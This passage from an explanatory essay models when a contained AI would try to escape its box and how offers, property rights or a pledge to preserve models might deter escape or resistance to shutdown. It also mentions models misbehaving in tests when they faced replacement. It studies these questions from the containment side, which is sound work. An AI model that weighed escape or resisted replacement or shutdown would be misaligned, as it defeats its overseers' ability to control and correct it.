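If life in the box is worth nothing to the AI, even a tiny chance of escape is worth taking. If an escape is worth 100 and staying is worth 1, the AI will wait unless its chance of success is above 1%. Good treatment is therefore most useful when combined with a strong box. When an attempt has only a 0.1% chance of working, an offer worth slightly more than 0.1 is enough to deter it. At a 50% chance, the offer would have to be worth more than 50, which might be more than people could safely give.

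Such offers might not work on a superintelligence. It would have to believe that people would keep their promises, and it might accept an offer only until its chances improved. Giving property rights to an AI that people are trying to contain also looks risky, because it could spend its money on more computers or human helpers. Salib and Goldstein's proposal makes more sense for AIs that already work in the outside world.

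Other offers give an AI fewer resources it could use to fight. In 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, partly because some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. Storing a copy costs little, and an AI that expects to be stored rather than deleted has less to gain by resisting shutdown. However, somebody could steal the stored copy or switch it back on.
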